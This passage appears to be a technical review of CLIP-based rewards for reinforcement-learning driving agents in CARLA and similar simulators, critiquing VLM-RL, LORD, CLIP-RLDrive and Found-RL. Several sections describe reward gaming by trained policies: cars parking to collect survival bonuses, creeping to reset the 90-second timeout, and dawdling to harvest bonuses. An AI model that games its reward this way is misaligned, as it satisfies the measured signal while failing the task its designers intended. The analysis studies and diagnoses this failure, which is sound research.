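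This departure from the theorem makes the reward more sensible. If the reward were equal to c, a car would be rewarded for being on an empty road, even if it parked there. Under R, CLIP in effect sets a target speed for each scene, so a car that parks on a road with a score of 0 gets no reward, while one that stops for an obstacle is rewarded for stopping.

A policy could exploit this design by finding places where standing still is rewarded and staying there. A parked car can easily be in the middle of its lane, point along the road and hold a steady position, which earns it the maximum on the three hand-written factors and makes its reward per step 1 − z. Wherever the score is −0.03 or lower, the car earns the maximum reward because its target speed there is zero. It is also unlikely to crash. The 90-second rule does little to prevent this, because a car can restart the clock by briefly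 reaching 1 kilometre per hour. With v_max at 30 kilometres per hour, doing so would lower the speed term by a thirtieth for one step.

The main policy clearly did not spend its time this way. On the test routes it averaged 19.3 kilometres per hour, completed 97 per cent of the distance and succeeded on 93 per cent of the routes. In denser traffic, with 40 other cars, success fell to 80 per cent. The average collision speed there was only 0.11 kilometres per hour, so few of the failed drives can have ended with the car driving into something at speed. The car may have been nearly stationary at contact, stood still for too long or left its lane, and the published averages do not separate these. The figures fit either a policy that hesitates in traffic or a cautious one that other cars bump into.

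The policy never receives CLIP's scores and has to choose a speed from its map. If several situations look the same on the map but CLIP's scores give them different targets, the speed that maximises the speed term on average is the median of those targets, ignoring effects on later steps. For example, if the target should be 20 kilometres per hour in five such situations and CLIP's errors reduce it to 0 in two of them, the best speed is still 20. If the errors affect three of the five, the best speed is 0. Scattered errors therefore have little effect, but when CLIP makes the same error in most situations of one kind, the policy's speed is wrong by the full amount of that error.

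### The score in individual scenes

Huang and colleagues plot the similarities through three scenes in which the car does something wrong. As the car approaches and hits a vehicle ahead, the similarity to the clear-road sentence falls, the similarity to the collision sentence rises, and the contrast score declines steadily. The decline begins before contact, so the target speed can drop while there is still time to brake.

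In a side collision, the similarity to the clear-road sentence hardly falls during the impact, so a reward based on that sentence alone would barely change. The similarity to the collision sentence peaks clearly, however, and the contrast score drops as it should. This is the best evidence for using both sentences, though "no car accidents" may be a poor choice of phrase, since CLIP handles negation poorly.

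The score fails when the car leaves the road. The image becomes less similar to both sentences at once, and the two drops roughly cancel, leaving c almost flat. This is a real instance of the gap in the theorem. Huang and colleagues attribute it to their choice of goals, which describe collisions but not the edge of the road. In training, the centring term and the 3-metre rule penalise the car instead, so this error need not affect the policy.

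The failure may also depend on what lies beside the road. In an off-road scene that Yang and colleagues plot, the semantic reward drops sharply once the car has drifted far enough to risk a collision. They weight the two similarities at 0.2 each instead of 0.5, but equal weights only scale the difference between the similarities and cannot make a flat difference fall, so the scene must have produced a different pattern of similarities.

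No hand-written factor covers traffic lights, and Huang and colleagues say their framework does not yet consider them. An empty junction with a red light matches the description of a clear road with no accident. Even a perfect image-text model would therefore give it a high score, and the reward would favour driving through. The error would come from the choice of sentences, so a better CLIP could not correct it.

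In one of two further scenes that show the complete reward, the car approaches a stationary vehicle too fast, and its reward stays near zero until about step 40. The car then brakes and the reward rises, peaking between steps 80 and 100, when the car is standing still behind the obstacle. After step 110 the car moves forward again and the reward drops sharply. The contrast score had been falling throughout the approach, so the car received its highest reward in a place that the theorem's reward would have ranked low. Stopping was right here, but if the vehicle ahead had broken down for good, the same reward would keep rewarding the car for waiting behind it.

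In the second scene, a car travelling at about 25 km/h slows behind a stationary vehicle, stops, and sets off again when the vehicle leaves. Its reward stays high, dipping slightly when it brakes late and when it accelerates too hard.

The researchers selected these individual scenes, which show that the score can work but not how often it does. The trained policy's behaviour provides broader evidence. Its average speed was 23.8 kilometres per hour on empty roads, 19.3 among 20 other cars and 16.1 among 40. Other cars inevitably cause some slowing, but two policies trained on other rewards slowed by less than 1 kilometre per hour in the same tests, so the target speed probably taught this policy to drive more slowly in traffic.

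### Four CLIP models and one fixed band

VLM-RL normally uses ViT-bigG-14, a CLIP model with over a billion parameters trained on 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. Huang and colleagues also trained policies with three smaller models. The smallest, ViT-B-32, has 86 million parameters and divides the picture into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The larger models divide it into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which keeps more detail about small objects such as cars seen from above.

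In a side collision, the smallest model's score stayed near −0.02, while the largest model's score fell to −0.14 during the impact and recovered as the vehicles separated. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models understand the scene better and provide better learning signals. That seems right for this one scene, but most of the drop has no effect on training. The band ends at −0.03, where the target speed is already zero, so a score of −0.14 produces the same reward as −0.03, and the reward can be the same for a near miss and a crash.

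The driving results do not follow model size:

| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Driving during training |
|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | Routes and distance similar to the largest model's, at much lower speed |
| ViT-L-14 | Highest speed and highest collision rate |
| ViT-H-14 | About 2 km/h and the lowest collision rate |
| ViT-bigG-14 | Competitive speed and distance, moderate collision rate |

The car trained with the second-largest model hardly moved, while the one trained with the smallest completed about as many routes as the one trained with the largest. The kneeling robot, however, had succeeded only with the largest model. Huang and colleagues interpret the results as trade-offs between safety and efficiency, with the largest model balancing the two best.

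The fixed band suggests another explanation, though this is an inference that the paper does not test. Different CLIP models can have different typical similarities, so the same scene may get a score of −0.01 from one and −0.04 from another, even if both rank scenes equally well. If one model's scores on ordinary roads range from −0.03 to 0, its targets range from standstill to full speed. A second model might score every scene 0.02 lower, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Its targets would never exceed a third of maximum speed, and they would be zero for every scene that the first model scored below −0.01, so its car would crawl.

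The observed speeds fit this account. A score that stays near −0.02 sets a constant target of a third of maximum speed, and the car with the smallest model drove slowly. Scores mostly below −0.03 would explain the car at 2 kilometres per hour, and scores mostly above 0 would explain the fast car with the most collisions. Huang and colleagues write that they set the band empirically, presumably for the largest model. A histogram of each model's scores over ordinary driving would test this explanation. Until then, an unlucky offset explains the nearly stationary car at least as well as poor understanding of traffic does. Such an offset would be a form of inherited error that no comparison of rankings could detect.

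If the smallest model's score is as flat in ordinary traffic as it was in that one crash, its result also raises doubts about how much CLIP contributes. A constant score carries no information about other cars. The policy would have been learning from a fixed target speed, three hand-written factors and the loss of future reward after a crash, yet it completed about as many routes as the policy with the largest model. A control with a constant target speed and no CLIP would measure CLIP's contribution directly. It would need to use the best constant speed, since a badly chosen one would make CLIP look more useful than it is.

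The limits of the band appear again in the later project. Yang and colleagues report that the semantic reward stays at 0 when several vehicles are close together in a rear-end collision scene, which they describe as limited sensitivity to changes in risk. If 0 is the bottom of the normalised scale, the score had probably reached the lower limit and could not fall any further. They add terms based on the measured distance to other vehicles.

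Their change of weights also alters the target speed, assuming that they apply the band in the same way. With weights of 0.2, similarities of 0.21 and 0.23 give a score of −0.004 and a z of 0.87, compared with a z of 0.67 in VLM-RL. The same CLIP similarities thus allow a considerably higher speed.

One alternative is to adjust the scale during training. *Found-RL* (2026) warns that CLIP's absolute probabilities can be noisy and depend heavily on the complexity of the image, and rescales its CLIP bonus by a running mean and standard deviation. This would remove a constant offset between two models, but it also makes the reward for a given image depend on what the policy has encountered recently.

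### One sentence or two

Huang and colleagues also trained versions with only the positive or only the negative goal. A further version kept both sentences but replaced the policy's map with CARLA's built-in overhead segmentation image. The test used ten fixed routes, with these averages:

| Version | Average speed (km/h) | Route completion | Collision speed (km/h) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
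| Both goals | 19.3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Negative goal only | 19.2 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Positive goal only | 19.4 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| Both goals, CARLA's map | 18.5 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

All versions drove at about the same speed, and the version with both goals succeeded more often, but the test was small. Three training runs on ten routes would make 30 drives, of which the version with both goals completed about 28 and the version with only the negative goal about 23. If the drives were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues also tested the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to raise every version's score.

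The training results are stronger evidence because they cover far more driving. The car with both goals completed 4.4 routes per episode, compared with about 3 for either goal alone, and drove nearly 6,000 steps between collisions, compared with 2,500 to 3,000. Together with the side-collision plot, these results make it likely that the contrast helps.

It is less certain how much of the gain comes from the second sentence, because the band causes a problem here too. If similarities are near 0.2, as in the worked example, a score based only on the negative goal is about −0.2 at full weight or −0.1 at half weight. Both are far below −0.03, so the target speed would always be zero. But the negative-only car averaged 19.2 kilometres per hour, so its score must have been scaled differently. A score based only on the positive goal would be far above 0, so the target would always be full speed.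 The single-goal versions may therefore have done worse partly because their scaling was poorly chosen.

The two goals performed almost equally when used alone, which is surprising because "drives safely" did poorly in LORD's image version. VLM-RL's positive goal describes a visible state of the road, and its reward also contains lane and speed terms that LORD lacked. Either difference could explain why the positive goal did about as well as the negative one. Ye and colleagues' argument against desired goals may apply only to vague ones.

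The version with CARLA's map used both sentences in its reward but succeeded on only 78 per cent of the routes. Changing how the policy perceives the road reduced success about as much as removing one of the two sentences from the reward.

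## When image-text scores were the only reward in CARLA, the cars stood still

Huang and colleagues compared VLM-RL with 13 other methods in CARLA. Four of these used CLIP's image-text scores as their only reward, and their cars averaged less than 0.5 kilometres per hour in training and completed no test routes. VLM-RL, which combines CLIP's scores with hand-written reward terms for driving, succeeded on 93 per cent of its routes.

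### The comparison

Every policy trained for a million steps in Town 2, with the same traffic and the same rules for ending an episode as VLM-RL. Each method had three training runs with different random seeds. The launch command in the *VLM-RL* model card runs the simulator at 15 frames a second, so if each step is one frame, a million steps is about 18.5 hours of driving. The team then tested the best checkpoint from each run on ten fixed routes.

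The four CLIP-only methods turn similarity into a reward in different ways. VLM-SR, from *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, applies a threshold to give a reward of 1 or 0. RoboCLIP, as adapted here, uses the similarity between each frame and a sentence as the reward. VLM-RM uses "a car" as its baseline and "a car is driving safely" as its goal, while LORD rewards dissimilarity to a collision.

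LORD-Speed adds a speed reward to LORD. Two more methods in the table below use no VLM during training. TIRL gives a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 at every other step, and REvolve uses a reward function that GPT-4 wrote with human feedback.

| Method | Training speed (km/h) | Distance per training episode (m) | Training episodes with a collision | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL (collision penalty only) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.3% | 0 |
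| VLM-SR | 0.31 | 5.6 | 19% | 0 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.47 | 34 | 29% | 0 |
| VLM-RM | 0.15 | 7.5 | 16% | 0 |
| LORD | 0.08 | 4.9 | 9.5% | 0 |
| LORD-Speed | 18.1 | 817 | 92% | 0.67 |
| REvolve | 17.6 | 671 | 76% | 0.83 |
| VLM-RL | 17.4 | 1,780 | 68% | 0.93 |

### Low collision rates without driving

LORD's car had a collision in 9.5 per cent of episodes, about a seventh of the rate for VLM-RL's car, but it drove only 5 metres per episode, against 1,780 for VLM-RL's. Per kilometre, LORD's car had about 19 collisions and VLM-RL's about 0.4.

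Measuring collisions by distance penalises a parked car, because other vehicles can hit it while it covers no ground. LORD does better when measured by time. Its car averaged 16,852 steps between collisions, compared with 5,920 for VLM-RL. But the same table lists 6.93 collisions per 1,000 steps for LORD, whereas 16,852 steps between collisions would mean 0.06. The higher figure probably averages only episodes with a crash, so it mostly reflects how early those crashes happened. The published collisions per kilometre are also far higher than dividing collisions by distance would give, probably for the same reason.

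A car can also avoid collisions by driving off the road before it reaches other traffic. Chen-SAC, which has a hand-written reward, averaged 19.9 kilometres per hour in training and crashed in 12 per cent of episodes. Its average episode covered only 148 metres, so most of its drives must have ended when it left its lane. It succeeded on 8 per cent of routes in the test.

Collision speed has the same weakness. VLM-RM had the lowest in the test, 0.003 kilometres per hour, but its car travelled only 36 metres in total. The ten routes total about 2.1 kilometres, judging by the distances covered by cars that finished them all.

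VLM-RL's own collision rate also depends on how far the car drives. Training episodes could run to 3,000 metres, while a test route averages about 210, so a car can crash in 68 per cent of training episodes and still succeed on 93 per cent of test routes. At 0.4 collisions per kilometre, roughly 8 per cent of drives as short as the test routes would contain a collision, which is close to the observed failure rate.

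### Why the cars stopped

Huang and colleagues attribute the CLIP-only failures to the difference between robotics and driving. A robot's task often has a definite goal that CLIP can recognise, whereas good driving combines several aims that change with the traffic. This may partly explain the failures, but TIRL's car also stood still, and its reward did not use CLIP.

TIRL's highest possible total is 0, and a parked car earns it as long as nothing hits it. No behaviour can score higher, although Huang and colleagues call standing still a local optimum, meaning a solution that beats only similar ones. The policy learned to maximise the reward it was given, which included no incentive to move.

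LORD, VLM-RM and the adapted RoboCLIP probably had a related problem, because their rewards are largely a bonus for surviving, whether or not the car moves. In highway-env, where Ye and colleagues reported that LORD outperformed competing methods, the car had to drive to collect this bonus, but in CARLA it could collect it while stopped.

Suppose LORD's reward averages 0.75 per step, at 15 steps a second. An episode ends if the car stays below 1 kilometre per hour for 90 seconds, so a parked car collects about 1,000. An inexperienced policy that sets off and crashes after 20 seconds collects 225. A skilled driver would collect about 6,000 by the time it reached the 3,000-metre limit at 20 kilometres per hour. But a car that crept forward just often enough to restart the 90-second clock could continue for hours and collect more, so the best policy, ignoring the discount on later rewards, would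 hardly drive at all.

The published averages suggest that some cars restarted the clock. Dividing distance by speed gives an average training episode of about 180 seconds for VLM-RM and 260 for RoboCLIP. A second estimate, from the collision rate and the number of steps between collisions, gives 187 and 244 seconds. Both cars must therefore have reached 1 kilometre per hour from time to time. They may have learned to do so, but the training algorithm's random exploratory actions could produce the same movements.

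VLM-SR could have failed for a different reason. If images of ordinary traffic never passed its threshold, every reward was 0 and the policy had nothing to learn from. If most images passed, the reward was another survival bonus. The paper does not report what share of images passed, so it is unclear which happened.

The team's changes to the rival methods may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues replaced RoboCLIP's single reward per episode with one for every frame because they considered driving too complex for the original. This gives the policy more frequent feedback, but it also rewards the car for every additional step. VLM-RM's goal, "a car is driving safely", is the kind of abstract instruction that the team says these models struggle to interpret. LORD originally chose lane changes and speeds, but here it controlled steering and throttle directly, a difference the team acknowledges.

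The versions of VLM-RL with a single sentence averaged more than 19 kilometres per hour in the test, including one that used only the collision sentence, as LORD does. The lack of a second sentence therefore does not by itself explain why LORD's car stood still. The single-sentence versions also kept VLM-RL's target speed and three hand-written driving factors, which none of the CLIP-only methods had. LORD-Speed supports the same conclusion, since adding a speed reward was enough to get the car moving, though it then crashed in 92 per cent of training episodes.

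### How to identify the cause

The discussion of the *VLM-RM* blog post contains a useful test for whether the reward or the training is at fault. Some of the project's simulated humanoid robots fell over at the end of an episode. The team blamed the training, because a robot that stayed upright would have earned more reward than the trained ones did.

The same test would work for the parked cars. Researchers could record a competent drive, perhaps by VLM-RL's own car, and add up the reward it would have received under LORD. If that total is higher than the parked car's, LORD's policy failed to learn behaviour that its reward scored higher. If it is lower, training worked and the problem is the reward. Huang and colleagues report speeds, distances and collisions for each method, but not the total reward each policy collected.

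A second experiment would replace every CLIP score with the average score. If the car still parks, differences between CLIP's scores for particular scenes aren't needed to explain its behaviour. If it starts to drive, those differences were discouraging movement, perhaps because CLIP gave higher scores to views from a parked car than from a moving one. That could be inherited error, exploitation or both. It would be exploitation if the policy had learned to park where the view scored especially well, which a record of CLIP's average score per step during training would show.

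The team could measure the effect of the adaptations by training RoboCLIP with its original video reward and VLM-RM with the sentences used in VLM-RL. The *VLM-RL* model card links to the code and gives commands for training the baselines, so other researchers could run these experiments too.

### Where 10.5 and 104.6 per cent come from

The abstract of *VLM-RL* claims a 10.5 per cent reduction in collision rate and a 104.6 per cent increase in route completion compared with state-of-the-art baselines. The training results show that each percentage refers to a different baseline:

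(0.76 − 0.68) / 0.76 = 10.5%, against REvolve

(4.4 − 2.15) / 2.15 ≈ 104.6%, against LORD-Speed

The 76 per cent collision rate and the 2.15 completed routes came from different rivals, but this does not exaggerate VLM-RL's lead. VLM-RL's collision rate was 26 per cent lower than LORD-Speed's, and it completed 132 per cent more routes than REvolve. The team appears to have picked the strongest rival on each measure from among the cars that could drive. Eight of the 13 rivals had lower collision rates than VLM-RL, but none of those eight averaged even one completed route per training episode.

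The evidence for the 10.5 per cent figure is weak. It comes from a difference of 0.08 in collision rate, while REvolve's collision rate had a standard deviation of 0.28 across its three training runs. The increase in completed routes is much larger than the variation between runs, but it counts routes finished in one long training episode. In the test, route completion means the share of a route that the car covered, and VLM-RL reached 0.97, compared with 0.92 for REvolve and 0.87 for LORD-Speed.

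VLM-RL had a test success rate of 0.93, against 0.83 for REvolve. If each run was tested once on each route, the difference is three drives out of 30. Only one set of results would then fit REvolve's standard deviation of 0.24: two runs completed all ten routes and one completed five. Two policies trained without a VLM would therefore have had perfect scores, while VLM-RL's runs averaged a little over nine routes. VLM-RL may mainly have been more consistent, but three runs per method are too few to establish this.

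Huang and colleagues also tested VLM-RL in four towns not used in its training, comparing it with REvolve and ChatScene-SAC, which has a hand-written reward. VLM-RL succeeded on every route in Town 1, where the others succeeded on 72 and 67 per cent. In Towns 3 and 5 it succeeded on 87 per cent, and neither of the others exceeded 77. In Town 4, which had much longer routes, it tied with ChatScene-SAC at 70 per cent.

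In Town 2, all three methods completed every route when there was no other traffic. With 40 other cars, VLM-RL succeeded on 80 per cent of routes, ChatScene-SAC on 77 and REvolve on 73. VLM-RL's advantage was clearer in collision speed, which was 0.11 kilometres per hour, compared with 2.71 for ChatScene-SAC and 3.53 for REvolve.

### The missing run without CLIP

These results show that VLM-RL's complete reward can train a good driver, but not how much CLIP adds. ChatScene-SAC and REvolve use entirely different reward formulas from VLM-RL, and none of the team's variants replaced CLIP's score with a constant while keeping the hand-written factors.

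A second missing training run would set the target speed from the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead, which the simulator provides exactly. If a car trained this way drove as well as VLM-RL, CLIP would only be using extra computation to estimate that distance. If VLM-RL did better, perhaps at junctions or beside cars about to pull out, CLIP would be adding information that the distance alone lacks.

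*Physics-Informed Reward Framework for Vision-Language Driven Safe Autonomous Driving* also tests distance, but in the opposite order. Yang and colleagues start with CLIP's semantic score alone, which directly adjusts the car's speed. They then add the distance to other vehicles and the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how hard a driver should accelerate or brake given the gap ahead. Later versions add a safety constraint and a penalty for following too closely. Because every version includes CLIP's score, the series measures how much distance improves on that score, but not whether the score would improve a reward already based on distance.

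In dense traffic, the complete version succeeded on 94 per cent of routes. When the researchers loosened the safety constraint until it had no effect, it still succeeded on 87 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for VLM-RL with the same number of surrounding cars. The gap is consistent with the idea that CLIP's score leaves out useful information about distance, but it is only suggestive because the two papers used different implementations.

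### A comparison with and without CLIP

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained driving policies with and without CLIP's help. They used PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that maximises reward while adjusting a penalty to keep the cost of collisions within a budget. At each step, the version with CLIP received a bonus:

bonus = 0.1 · κ · (p + 1) / 2

κ = | 2σ(100 · (p − n)) − 1 |

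Here p is the image's average similarity to a group of positive sentences, n is its average similarity to a group of negative sentences, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. CLIP's score for the negative sentences was also used to adjust the collision penalty, but had a negligible effect on it.

The factor κ measures how far apart the two similarities are, regardless of which is higher. With p at 0.21 and n at 0.19, the bonus is about 0.046. With the two values swapped, so that the image looks more like danger, it is about 0.045. The bonus therefore hardly distinguishes a clearly safe-looking scene from an equally dangerous-looking one. It also adds a small reward at every step where CLIP's two similarities differ clearly in either direction, so this setup would also need a run with a constant bonus.

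In the MetaDrive simulator, the effect of CLIP's bonus depended on the difficulty of the setting. Tetteh and Fleming count an episode as catastrophic if its collision cost is more than four times the budget. In the hardest setting, with the densest traffic and the largest map, the bonus reduced the share of such episodes from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent over ten training runs per method. In the medium setting the share was 26 per cent without CLIP and 28 with it, and in the easiest it rose from 14 to 32.7 per cent.

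Retraining the same configuration changed these rates by about 7 to 8 percentage points, so the size of the improvement in the hardest setting is uncertain. Some of the improvement may also have come from the agent driving less. In that setting, 28.6 per cent of episodes with CLIP had no collision cost but very little task reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without it.

The researchers then looked for warnings before collisions on a simulated race track with barriers. None of the CLIP signals rose during the 40 steps before an impact. But in VLM-RL's rear-end collision, the contrast score started to decline before the cars touched. The images were different, so CLIP scores may give earlier warning of another car than of a barrier. The VLM-RL plot shows only one selected scene, though, and checking all of that policy's collisions in the same way would better test whether the scores give enough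 warning for a car to brake in time.

The race-track experiment also included policies rewarded with VLM-RL's contrast score but not its target speed or lane terms. No policy, with or without CLIP, completed the first stage of the track. Those with lower collision costs had mostly just travelled less far.

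## CLIP-RLDrive and Found-RL: scoring the action instead of the scene

The methods described so far use CLIP to score the scene, and the policy must learn over many drives which actions lead to higher-scoring scenes. CLIP can also compare a picture of the traffic with sentences describing actions, such as slowing down or speeding up. The policy then gets a bonus whenever it takes the action whose sentence best fits the picture.

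*CLIP-RLDrive* (Doroudian and Taghavifar, 2024) tried scoring the action instead of the scene at a single intersection. *Found-RL*, by a group that includes Huang and Sheng of VLM-RL, is a more elaborate version in CARLA. CLIP learned from internet captions, which mostly describe what a picture shows rather than what a driver should do next, so both teams retrained it on driving examples before using its scores.

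### A left turn across traffic

Doroudian and Taghavifar train a policy to turn a car left at a four-way intersection without traffic lights, simulated in highway-env. The car follows a fixed path, so the policy only chooses, once a second, whether to slow down, keep its speed or speed up. It receives the last four greyscale frames from above, which show how the other vehicles are moving. An episode ends when the car crashes or reaches its destination, or after 30 seconds.

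To retrain CLIP, the researchers collected 500 frames of the intersection and paired each with a one-sentence instruction. They adjusted only the last layer of a small model, ViT-B/32. During training, the instruction that best fits the current picture becomes the suggested action. The simulator's own reward is 1 for an efficient speed, −5 for a collision and 2 for reaching the destination. If the car's action matches the suggestion, it also receives 1.2 times the cosine similarity between picture and instruction. With a similarity of 0.3, that is 0.36. (The paper's equation for the total reward omits the matching condition, but the text and pseudocode include it.)

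This makes the bonus all or nothing, even when CLIP's scores for two actions are nearly equal. If "slow down" has a similarity of 0.300 and "drive faster" 0.299, slowing down earns a bonus of 0.36 and speeding up earns none.

The researchers trained two algorithms with and without the bonus: PPO, and DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the total future reward of each action and picks the highest. Each policy then drove 100 test episodes per setting. The cells give the percentages of successes, collisions and time-outs:

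| Method | 1 other vehicle at the start | 3 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 70 / 30 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| DQN with CLIP | 96 / 4 / 0 | 84 / 16 / 0 | 72 / 28 / 0 |
| PPO | 78 / 22 / 0 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 |
| PPO with CLIP | 38 / 8 / 54 | 38 / 20 / 42 | 26 / 26 / 48 |

The DQN gains are too large to be explained by chance in the test traffic, though the paper reports no repeated training runs. But the policies trained without CLIP are a weak baseline. Their reward hardly rose over the 8,000 training steps, about two and a quarter hours of driving. They never timed out, and they crashed more often as traffic increased, as would a car that always accelerated. With the CLIP bonus, DQN may simply have learned to give way earlier in training than it would have from crashes alone. Longer training without CLIP would show whether any advantage remained.

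With PPO, the CLIP bonus cut the success rate by at least half in two of the three settings. Collisions also fell, but mostly because so many cars never finished the turn. Of the episodes that ended in a success or a crash, PPO succeeded in 83, 66 and 50 per cent with CLIP in the three settings, and in 78, 60 and 56 per cent without it.

Doroudian and Taghavifar warn that an added reward can displace the original goal, citing a simulated bicycle that circled to stay upright instead of riding to its destination. Their own reward could have a similar effect. At a similarity of 0.3, a car that crosses in 10 steps, spends 5 of them at an efficient speed and always matches the suggestion receives 3.6 + 5 + 2 = 10.6. A car that always matches but dawdles for all 30 steps, never reaching an efficient speed, receives 10.8. PPO gave more weight to bonuses far in the future than DQN did, because its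 discount factor was 0.99 rather than 0.95.

The researchers report higher training reward for PPO with CLIP than without, even though its test success was much lower. That looks like exploitation of the CLIP bonus, but a half-trained, erratic policy explains the time-outs at least as well. In their comparison of suggested and actual actions, the PPO car often failed to match the suggestion, especially when the suggestion was to slow down, so it was not collecting the bonus efficiently.

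### Whose judgment the bonus carries

Each of the 500 instructions records a decision about whether a good driver would slow down in that frame. The paper does not identify who or what made these decisions, which CLIP extends to similar pictures. Rocamonde and colleagues needed one sentence per task and no labelled images, so this method may rely on much more human judgment, though providing 500 labels is still far less work than rating all 8,000 training steps.

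It is also unclear what language contributes. With three possible actions, the sentences serve as three category names, and an ordinary image classifier trained on the same 500 frames might provide an equally good bonus. Doroudian and Taghavifar test neither such a classifier nor CLIP without retraining. They show the retrained model's predictions for a few scenes but do not report its accuracy on a separate set of labelled frames. The DQN car mostly followed the model's suggestions and still crashed in 28 per cent of episodes with six vehicles. Recording whether its last actions before each crash matched the suggestions would help to show how many of those crashes resulted from bad suggestions.

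*Found-RL* takes its labels from other driving programs. The team recorded about 1.37 million steps driven by CARLA's built-in autopilot and by Roach, a policy that earlier researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. A script captioned each step, writing "braking hard" wherever the brake was above 0.5, for example. Nobody had to label images by hand, but the CLIP bonus reflects the habits of those two programs. Found-RL also takes its hand-written reward from the Roach project, so the bonus partly reflects what Roach learned from a similar formula.

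The recordings leave out the moments just before a collision. This keeps CLIP from learning a crash-causing mistake as the right action, but it also removes some of the emergencies in which good advice would matter most.

### Motion blindness and probability dilution

*Found-RL* identifies two faults in CLIP as a source of reward. The first, which it calls dynamic blindness, is that the image network cannot detect quantities such as the car's speed. Suppose an overhead picture shows the car 12 metres behind a stationary van. If the car is standing still, it doesn't need to brake. If it is moving at 8 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 10.7 metres to stop, so it has to brake now. The picture is the same in both cases, so CLIP gives "braking" the same similarity score.

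Probability dilution comes from converting similarities into probabilities over a long list of sentences. The conversion, called softmax, is

P(a) = exp(τ · cos a) / Σ exp(τ · cos a′)

where cos a is the similarity of the picture to the sentence for action a, the sum runs over all sentences on the list, and τ is a constant. Take τ = 100, a similarity of 0.30 for the right sentence and 0.28 for every other. The right sentence then has e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of any single rival. On a list of 30 its probability is 7.4/(7.4 + 29), or 20 per cent. On a list of 720 it is 7.4/(7.4 + 719), or 1 per cent, although the picture fits it exactly as well as before.

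### From 720 sentences to one bonus

To fix this, the team adds the missing information to the text. They divide speed into four bands, from "The car is currently stopped" to "The car is driving at a high speed", and the route into six commands, such as turning left at the intersection. Combining these with six descriptions of throttle or braking and five of steering gives 4 × 6 × 6 × 5 = 720 sentences. At each step the simulator supplies the car's speed and command, and the program compares the picture only with the 30 sentences that match both.

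The speed bands are coarse. Cars travelling at 2 and 4.4 (apparently in metres per second) both count as "moderate", though the faster one needs almost five times the distance to stop. The sentences also leave out the speed of other vehicles, so CLIP can account for it only if the drawing shows it.

Next, the program takes the probability of the action the car chose and subtracts that of the most probable alternative, ignoring near-synonyms such as "braking hard" for "braking". If this margin is negative, the program sets it to 0. In the example with 30 sentences, the right action has a margin of 0.203 − 0.027 = 0.176. The program then subtracts the running mean of these margins, divides by their running standard deviation and limits the result to between −1 and 1. With a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the right action gets the maximum of 1. Any action with a margin of 0 comes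 out at −2, which the limit raises to −1. The "bonus" can therefore be a penalty, and CLIP's second choice is penalized as much as its last whenever both have a margin of 0.

With all 720 sentences, the margin in the example would be 0.0088, twenty times smaller than with the shorter list. But if every margin shrank by the same factor, the rescaling, which divides by the standard deviation, would restore them. The shorter list may therefore be useful for its information about speed and route rather than for its larger margins. *Found-RL* has no training runs that omit the conditioning, the margin or the rescaling, so their separate effects are unknown.

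Because the program subtracts the running mean, the bonus should average roughly zero, so a car gains little just by surviving, unlike under LORD. The margin still depends on the scene as well as the action. A car at a red light may match "idling" clearly, while a busy junction splits the probability among several actions. A policy can earn more by staying where the match is clear, at least until the running mean rises to match.

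The average margin rose for about 300,000 steps and then levelled off. The team takes this as a sign that the car had stopped making gross errors, such as turning against its route. It could also mean that the car was spending more time in easy scenes. Scoring successive versions of the policy on the same set of scenes would distinguish between these explanations.

The team tested the retrained CLIP on 20,000 recorded steps it had set aside. Most mistakes were between degrees of the same action, such as "accelerating" and "accelerating fast", and CLIP almost never confused left with right. This is good evidence that CLIP learned to recognise what the recorded drivers did, but the test did not measure whether those actions were the best available.

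### The bonus and the action suggestions

*Found-RL* also uses a generative VLM, InternVL3-1B, which the team retrained on the same recordings to output throttle, steering and brake. Its suggestions change how the policy learns but do not change the reward. One method, Value-Margin Regularization (VMR), pushes the critic, the network that estimates an action's total future reward, to value the VLM's action above the one the car took. The other, Advantage-Weighted Action Guidance (AWAG), trains the policy to imitate the VLM's action, but only where the critic rates that action above the policy's own.

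The team added each method separately to DrQ-v2, a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for images, so the results do separate the CLIP bonus from the suggestions. No version combines them. The success rates, in per cent, are averages of three training runs, except for the VLM driving by itself:

| Version | Leaderboard | NoCrash, Town 1 | NoCrash, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 alone | 38 | 66 | 77 |
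| With CLIP bonus | 57 | 65 | 71 |
| With VMR | 60 | 56 | 69 |
| With AWAG | 46 | 54 | 63 |
| InternVL3-1B driving | 49 | 68 | 60 |

Leaderboard and NoCrash are two standard sets of CARLA routes. The Leaderboard policies trained in four towns and drove in six, while the NoCrash policies trained only in Town 1.

The comparison between the first two rows is close to an experiment that VLM-RL did not include. Found-RL's ordinary reward sets a target speed that falls as the measured distance to an obstacle shrinks, so the comparison shows what CLIP adds to a reward that already includes distance. On the Leaderboard routes, the success rate was 19 percentage points higher with CLIP. With three runs per version and the reported spread, chance would produce a gap that large a little over one time in ten. On NoCrash, plain DrQ-v2 succeeded at least as often as every other DrQ-v2 version.

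The CLIP bonus reduced collisions with vehicles in all three settings, from 0.19 to 0.14 per kilometre on Leaderboard, from 0.56 to 0.32 in Town 1 and from 1.27 to 0.73 in Town 2. But the cars on NoCrash did not reach their destinations more often. They also drove about 10 per cent slower, so some may have got stuck instead of crashing, though the averages do not separate failures by cause.

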